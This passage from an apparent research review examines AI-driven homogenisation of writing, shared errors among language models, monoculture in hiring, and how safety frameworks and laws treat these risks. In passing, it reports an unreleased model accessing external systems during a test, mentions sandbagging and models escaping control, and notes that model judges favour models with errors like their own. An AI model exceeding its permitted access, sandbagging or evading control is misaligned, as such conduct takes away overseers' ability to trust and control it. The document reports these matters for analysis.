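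The finding that meaning stays the same comes from a separate experiment, in which three language models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Rewriting usually reduced the variance in complexity, in one case by half, though Llama 3 increased it when asked to correct the grammar of abstracts. Across all the texts, 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewritten versions were above 0.95.

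In texts whose authors' traits were known, rewriting also weakened the clues to those traits. A classifier's score for guessing the age group of members of Congress fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. Part of the fall may be because the classifier was trained only on unedited speeches. After rewriting, classifiers also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often.

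Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, point out that standard language can protect privacy and reduce bias against nonstandard dialects. But it can also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as missing function words.

### Favourite words in 34 languages

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for AI's influence in the vocabulary of news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences from articles published in 2020 and 2021. Juzek compared the completions with the original endings to find the words the model overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the original endings.

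Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while comparison words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5%. The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. They rose by 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by 29.9% in Japanese. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

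The overused words also had similar meanings across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the 200 most overused in 24 languages, and words for "innovative" in 18. This shared preference could push many languages in the same direction.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek lacked the information to correct for this. Some of the words were already becoming more common before 2022. The word lists are also specific to GPT models, since Gemini's word preferences correlated with GPT's at only 0.46.

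Using a favourite word more often does not necessarily reduce variety. Suppose writers choose "stress" 90% of the time and "emphasise" 10%. If they start using each half the time, the effective number of words rises from 1.4 to 2. Variety would fall below its original level only if "emphasise" passed 90%. Juzek does not conclude that languages are already becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

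### Scientific articles

*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a news report in *Nature*, describes a study of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of research publications. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more articles each, and the articles became more similar in both content and language.

This is closer to what Peterson's model predicts than a change in style alone would be. But the newspaper gives no figures for either change, and articles can also become more similar because researchers move to the same fashionable topics, including AI. Higher output could have the same effect if authors split one project into several papers. Comparing articles on the same topic, and counting only one per author, would help rule out these explanations.

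### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers estimate how much AI text is in circulation by running samples of web pages through detectors. Binoculars, the detector Sourati's team used, measures how predictable a text is to language models, because AI text is usually more predictable than human text. Pangram, another detector, was trained on labelled examples of AI and human text.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
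|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |

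The first two estimates come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), and the next two from a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used pages from the Internet Archive. All the estimates include text that people wrote and AI edited.

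The two figures for new pages agree, but only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew samples had a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. The estimates for all English pages differ more, at 33% and 10%. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used an open version of Pangram.

One reason for the gap is that Visokay's team corrected for the detector's mistakes. They used labelled texts to estimate how often it misses AI writing, and pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI writing to find, to estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing. The share of pages that a detector flags is

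flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

If the true share of AI pages were 33%, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have to miss about 72% of them to flag only 10% of all pages. That miss rate is very high, so other differences between the studies probably contribute. For example, Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which removes many menus and login pages.

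Detectors' published error rates vary with the test. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and the commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and every AI text. No errors in 200 human texts is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI are easier to classify than mixed ones. Binoculars did well on English in the tests that Sourati's team cites, but it detected only 15% of the non-English AI texts in a multilingual test by Visokay's team.

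Pew Research Center compared its detector with the commercial version, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Because most pages are human-written, detectors can agree often by chance. Two that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on 90.5% of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61 out of 1, which is enough for following a trend but not for judging a single author.

How much AI text ends up in future models' training data depends on which pages developers collect. In Common Crawl, a major source of training data, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer that favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore collect less AI text.

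The share has also risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. Visokay's team cites a study by the company Graphite that found a roughly stable share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the share among new articles is stable, the overall share can keep rising as new pages accumulate and old ones disappear. In the training experiments, keeping human text in the training data usually prevented runaway degradation but did not guarantee that rare content survived.

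### Other explanations for the changes

A change that begins in late 2022 may have causes other than ChatGPT. Reddit's users, Patch's contributors and the research topics on arXiv all change over time, and any of these changes could make texts more or less alike. The randomised experiments show that AI can cause convergence, but they don't show how much of the change in published text is due to AI.

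*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) compares papers by Chinese authors with papers by native English speakers before and after ChatGPT. An event that affected all scientists equally would change both groups' writing by the same amount, whereas ChatGPT's help with English should matter more to the Chinese authors. Juzek cites a similar pattern in earlier research, in which AI-favoured words spread more among scientists at universities in countries where English is not the main language.

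Even if AI is the cause, most of these studies cannot show whether people now write differently. The variance on Reddit would fall if some users posted uniform AI stories and everyone else wrote as before. Researchers could partly test this by repeating the analysis without the texts the detector flagged, though the detector may miss texts that AI only edited.

The opposite problem arises when people write the words but AI supplies the ideas. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. The article would be in the journalist's own style and no detector would flag it, even though ChatGPT chose the films. If many journalists did this, readers would hear about a smaller range of films, which is the narrowing Peterson describes.

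The evidence on style and substance also conflicts. Dolezal and colleagues link the growth of AI text to less variety of meaning and a more positive tone, but report no significant evidence that style became less varied, according to the abstract quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). Sourati's team found less variety of style, and little change in meaning when models rewrote texts. The findings may differ because someone who asks AI to polish a draft keeps their own ideas, while someone who asks for a whole web page also gets the ideas from AI. But the two studies also measured different things on different kinds of text, so this explanation needs testing on a single collection of texts.

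### Whether culture resists uniformity

刘's article says some people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. Juzek cites research showing that well-known markers can decline after publicity while other AI-favoured words keep spreading. The Pew data fit this pattern. In pages dated after ChatGPT's release, a set of typical AI words, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 25.7 in the first half of 2024, but only to 26.0 by the first half of 2026. Over the same last two years, em dashes more than doubled, from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Developers may also have changed how their models write, so the figures don't show that writers caused this pattern.

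According to the article, the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi sees a longer history of resistance to uniformity. Globalisation has reduced diversity by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, but new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. The article attributes this to people's desire to be distinctive, which grows stronger when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's.

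Peterson's model includes a similar corrective effect, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable as fewer people look for it. This works only if people notice what is missing. A writer can easily see that "delve" has become a cliché and stop using it, but it is much harder for a journalist to know that hundreds of others have received the same list of films.

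## Shared models and shared mistakes

Hundreds of journalists can share the same list of films and the list can still be good. Similarity does more damage when people rely on one system to catch another's mistakes, or on a second employer to notice what the first one missed. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical crops.

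### A better ranking that leaves every firm worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, whereas the comparison with crops suggests that it is safe until something unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

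Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A firm's own assessment ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. If a ranking doesn't put this candidate first, it puts them too low for any firm using that ranking to hire. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own assessment | Rival uses the algorithm |
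|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own assessment | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance of hiring the candidate, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their own assessments. This is because two separate assessments both miss the candidate only 25% of the time, while the shared algorithm misses 30% of the time and the second firm repeats the first one's mistake.

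Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided the rankings meet two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

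The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. In the example, the firms end up worse off only if the algorithm finds the outstanding candidate between about 67% and 75% of the time. Above that range, they do better sharing it than making two separate assessments. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

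### When every system rejects the same people

Applicants can be harmed even if the firms are not. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. Their measure is

homogenisation = observed share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed people independently

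Suppose three employers use systems that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all three reject 0.1% of these applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 100 out of 100,000. If the errors coincide, all three reject the same 10%, or 10,000 out of 100,000. The homogenisation score rises from 1 to 100, but auditing each system separately would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

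Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built from shared components to fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably increased these shared failures on three standard datasets for testing fairness. Building on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results. Training a simple classifier on top of the model produced more overlap than retraining the model itself. Knowing that two employers share a supplier is therefore not enough to tell how much their errors overlap.

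### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of shared mistakes in language models. It uses results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
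|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong option if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs of more accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

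Random guessing is a weak baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two implausible ones, two students working independently will often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and it partly attributes this to attractive wrong options. Human answers to the same questions would be a better baseline, but neither study reports how often people's wrong answers coincide.

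### Whether accurate models have to agree

One reply to these findings is that good models agree because they are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and correct for accuracy with a score called CAPA:

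CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two models that are 90% accurate should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 of them, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 82%, their score is 0.04. Two models that are 50% accurate should agree on 33.3%, so if they agree on 60%, their score is 0.40. The second pair scores higher despite agreeing less often, because its agreement exceeds what accuracy explains by much more. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

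Goel and colleagues calculated the score for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models had higher scores, so accuracy alone does not explain why their answers are alike.

The correction still assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. As models improve, their remaining errors may cluster on questions with one very tempting wrong option, or on questions whose official answer is itself wrong. Either would raise the similarity score without any shared flaw in the models. Goel's team found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence against difficulty as the main cause.

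### Models that check other models

Developers often use one model to grade another, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark a wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with errors like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

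A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. Question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained little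 of the gap. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may be defensible minority readings.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have got those problems right. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen's estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.1%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. Faulty questions may explain some of the 17 shared failures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the same possibility for confident errors shared by models from different companies.

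### Whether choosing different models helps

Choosing a checker from another company seems an obvious precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much it can achieve. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

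shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

The team measured those two correlations for pairs within and across model families, testing 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. The researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity rather than their text. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the verdicts gave a slightly higher share across families than within them. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

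Models that give different creative answers may still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts with their errors on ten tests. Once they controlled for ability, differences in meaning between the models' answers predicted shared errors weakly or not at all.

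A measure based on compression did better. It compresses two models' answers together to see how many patterns they share, then corrects for length and the mix of characters. Groups of five models that were diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the measure can be calculated without an answer key.

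### Shared verdicts where no answer is correct

Some questions call for judgement and have no answer key. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. Each model answered 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and the rest ideal ones.

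The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from the people's on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered more tightly. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as "reasonable" notice from a landlord. The law leaves "reasonable" open so that a court can weigh the circumstances, but the models answered as if there were a fixed rule.

The researchers judge that the models' typical answers were mostly close to people's. The exceptions often favoured governments or companies. When asked how long a government could detain an immigrant before deportation, the models gave a median answer of 90 days and people gave 10, although the models varied more than people did on this question. When asked what share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, the models gave a median of 5% and people gave 15%. If courts or companies relied on such answers,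 the same leaning could affect many cases at once. The study did not test any actual use of the answers.

### What has happened to job applicants

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring software that does not use language models. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position either recommended them or did not. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants the algorithm did not recommend.

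Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so independent decisions at that rate would have left about 3% with none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. For every number of applications, the share with no recommendation was higher than the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms that did not share a single vendor, and the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. The two datasets cover different jobs and stages of hiring, so the vendor may not explain all of the difference.

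The excess rejections were observed, but whether they were mistakes is unknown, because the study did not test whether the games predict performance at work. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's algorithms, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52, so none was shut out completely. In a simulation with a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

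The evidence on hiring by language models comes from simulations. Kim and colleagues had models rank real résumés for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter. Even when each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out only 0.3%, but they would have ignored merit, and some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-trained models from ten providers shut out 17.3% of applicants, compared with 5.6% for base models. The post-trained models' rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. This disparity matters more than the average because merit is less likely to explain it.

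Monoculture can also benefit some applicants. In another of Kim's simulations, each firm had one job to fill, so the number of people hired stayed much the same whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, the applicants it ranked highest got offers from every firm and could choose among them, so the people hired ended up in jobs they liked better. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. The pymetrics records show excess rejection at the screening stage, but not how many of the rejected applicants stayed out of work.

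## What safety frameworks, codes and laws say about it

Leading AI developers' safety frameworks focus on catastrophes and do not list homogenisation as a risk. US government guidance names homogenisation, but the guidance is voluntary. The EU's code of practice does not name homogenisation, though developers could add it to the risks they assess.

Most of the relevant material is in five documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, is a guide to the risks of generative AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice meant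 for providers of the most advanced models, who can follow it to comply with the AI Act.

| Document | Risks it addresses | How severe the harm must be | Homogenisation, monoculture and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | No mention |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | In none of its risk categories |
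| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | In none of its risk categories |
| NIST's guide | Twelve risks, from weapons information to intellectual property | No minimum | Discusses all three |
| The EU chapter | Four specified risks, plus others the provider identifies | A significant impact on the EU market | Not among the specified risks |

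### How the company policies divide up risk

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, and Research Categories, which it studies but does not consider ready for thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a Tracked Category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Research Categories include undermining safeguards and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that are less severe, and that it set a high bar for these categories so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

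Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its policy narrow and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Neither is well suited to addressing homogenisation. A usage policy restricts what customers do with a model, and asking for a metaphor about time doesn't break any rule. Researchers can measure homogenisation, but the company has no threshold at which it must act on their findings.

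The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took the same general approach. It set critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and discussed the risk of models escaping human control.

In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and classed a model as Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability. A company managing risks like these has little reason to cover repetitive writing in the same framework.

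### Instructions for everyday behaviour

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have a large effect on society. It says Claude should support good reasoning rather than heavy dependence on AI or a homogenisation of views, and should be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

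That states the concern clearly, though a model can only follow it within a conversation. Claude can offer someone several views on a question, but it normally cannot know that it has given the same metaphor or list of films to thousands of other people. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar limitation. Under it, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several, but a model could give every user the same balanced answer, with the same views missing each time.

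Anthropic's safety policy includes plans for systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, and for using AI to search development records for training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. Anthropic could test for homogenisation in those assessments, but the policy does not require it to.

### NIST's definition

NIST lists "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" among 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It describes undesired homogenisation as output that is too uniform, such as repetitive visual styles, and warns that such output can be wrong, lead to unreliable decisions or amplify bias. The word "undesired" implies that answers should agree in some tasks, but the definition includes no way to identify those tasks.

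The guide also covers how the problem spreads. Many products build on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one model can pass into every product built on it. Uniform output can also contribute to model collapse if later models train too heavily on it. People who defer too readily to automated systems can make homogenisation worse, which is consistent with the experiments where writers kept most of an assistant's draft.

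NIST treats algorithmic monoculture separately from homogenisation, as an example of a risk that exists beyond any single system or organisation. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way of grouping the risks that puts homogenisation with technical faults in a model. This separates repetition, which a single developer can test for, from reliance on shared models, which can't be detected by testing one product.

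The guide links each risk to the qualities of trustworthy AI that it threatens. It links homogenisation to fairness and reliability but not to safety, though it does link environmental impacts to safety.

One of NIST's suggested actions, MS-2.11-005, is to assess the proportion of synthetic data in a model's training data and check that the data is not overly uniform or AI-generated. NIST does not set a maximum share of synthetic data, and no simple limit follows from the theory of model collapse.

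NIST and OpenAI also choose their risks differently. NIST covers risks that already had supporting evidence and leaves out speculative risks from future systems. OpenAI looks for a plausible route to severe harm and says developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Homogenisation fits NIST's approach better, because researchers have measured it many times but have not connected it to a catastrophe.

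### What the EU code allows

The EU chapter requires companies that sign it to assess four specified systemic risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and to look for others. To find these, a company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, then decides which are systemic based on the characteristics of each.

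Companies could add homogenisation to that list as a risk to society as a whole. When drawing it up, they must consider information from the AI Office (the EU body that supervises these rules) and its panel of independent scientists. Either could therefore draw attention to homogenisation without waiting for a new version of the code.

Identifying a systemic risk has consequences. The company must:

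- describe scenarios in which the harm could occur
- test the model and estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- define measurable risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable
- monitor the risk after release
- hold back or restrict the model if the risk is not acceptable.

These duties give a company a reason not to identify homogenisation as a systemic risk. If it did, it would have to defend a limit on an effect that researchers still measure in conflicting ways, and it could lose the right to sell the model if the model exceeded that limit. Using other criteria would make this somewhat easier, since the company could commit to testing for and correcting the problem without inventing a precise cut-off.

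### Other laws

The AI Act has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The rule applies to high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, that keep learning after release. Model collapse involves a similar loop, but usually an assistant's text reaches its successor's training data through the web. The rule does not cover this, because the successor is a new model rather than the same system still learning.

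Other rules require companies to disclose their use of synthetic data. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes whether they generated synthetic data for training and which models they used. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether they use synthetic data generation in development.

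Almost every large developer uses some synthetic data, so disclosing its use does little to help judge the risk of collapse. Disclosing which models generated the data could be more useful. Researchers could then test one of the explanations Jiang and colleagues proposed for convergence, that assistants give similar answers because they learned from the same model. Neither disclosure would reveal how much unlabelled AI text a developer collected from the web.

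The US state laws on frontier AI are narrower. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specific conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets catastrophic harm.

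The requirement for a single incident excludes most forms of homogenisation. If different assistants at 100 hospitals made the same mistake about a drug, it could lead to one serious injury at each hospital over a year. The total would be above 50, but a regulator might treat the injuries as 100 separate accidents. The law also covers only certain kinds of conduct, and ordinary bad medical advice is not one of them.

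### Applying OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI adds a Tracked Category only if a risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. The table applies the criteria separately to outputs becoming more alike and to different systems making the same mistakes, because the results differ.

| Criterion | Writing and ideas become more alike | Systems make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable route to severe harm | Weak | Yes, if critical services rely on them |
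| Measurable: tests of ability closely track the potential for harm | No | Not yet |
| Severe: the harm reaches OpenAI's definition | Only as a sum of small losses | Possible |
| Net new: the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021 | Perhaps in scale | Perhaps in scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or cannot repair it | Mostly no | Possible |

OpenAI's measurability criterion requires a test of a model's abilities that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. This is the hardest criterion to meet, even though researchers have dozens of measures of diversity. Nobody has shown that severe harm is more likely when diversity scores are lower, and some measures give conflicting results on whether outputs are narrowing. Tests of shared errors are closer to what OpenAI requires, but most use exam questions rather than decisions in hospitals or banks.

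Homogenisation could cause severe economic harm without any event that looks like a disaster. If a billion people each lost $100 a year because AI gave them narrower information, the losses would reach $200 billion in two years, which fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm. No study has measured such a loss, and the knowledge-collapse models do not estimate one.

OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at the same scale or cost, so whether this harm is new depends on what counts as a new scale. Giving a billion people individual answers that share the same gaps might qualify, although web search already directed people to the same popular pages, and Kleinberg and Raghavan published their analysis of shared hiring algorithms in 2021, the year OpenAI uses as an example of its baseline. It is harder to argue that the harm requires a frontier model, because small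 open-weight models repeat themselves too.

Most narrowing is also gradual and at least partly reversible. A developer can change the prompt, retrain the model or return to an archive of human text. Some losses could be permanent, such as the disappearance of a language with few records, but the evidence does not show that AI is causing them. A shared error could do damage much faster if many institutions acted on it in the same week.

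OpenAI's five criteria therefore justify leaving out repetitive writing. They give a weaker reason for leaving out shared errors, because the Research Categories exist for risks that do not yet meet all five. These categories also cover abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

### Applying the EU test

The AI Act defines a systemic risk by three main features: it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the companies and products that use a model.

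Homogenisation clearly has the last feature, since an assistant's habits can reach every product built on it. Its impact on the market is debatable. It could also qualify by harming fundamental rights, if shared hiring models shut out the same people, or by harming society, if people lost access to minority views.

The main obstacle is the link to advanced abilities. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting want its obligations to apply only to risks specific to frontier models. General repetition doesn't fit that condition well, since tiny, older models also give repetitive answers. Shared errors fit it better because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. People also rely on models partly because they are capable, so better models could create more uniformity even if their answers were no more repetitive.

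The chapter's introduction also supports a broader reading. It tells companies to take the precautionary principle seriously when the science is incomplete, and to consider current trends in adoption when identifying risks. Adoption trends are relevant to homogenisation because it can grow as more people use a model, even if the model does not change. Under either reading, a company would have to make a judgement that the text leaves open.

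### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a company can handle a gradual risk to society. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked how well models could change people's beliefs, and recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to address the risk through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

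In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a Research Category. He agreed that much of the problem needed a response from society, but did not accept that this excused the company. The same reply applies to homogenisation, because schools and publishers can encourage people to write differently but only developers can change how their models are trained.

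Removing a category also affects what the public learns. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier model release. That promise does not cover risks outside the framework. OpenAI might still study them and publish the results, but outsiders cannot count on a comparable figure for every model.

In 2026, a legal requirement brought a related risk, harmful manipulation, back into a safety framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes it because the EU code requires companies to assess it. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set a threshold for manipulation, though it has defined tiers for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A threshold for homogenisation would probably be at least as hard to set, because there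 is no malicious user to detect and no single harmful output to count.

### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

Safety frameworks can require drastic action. OpenAI's requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. That makes sense for a model that could help create a new pandemic, but not for one that overuses the same metaphor. If companies added many milder risks to their frameworks, they would either have to overreact to them or get used to crossing thresholds without doing much.

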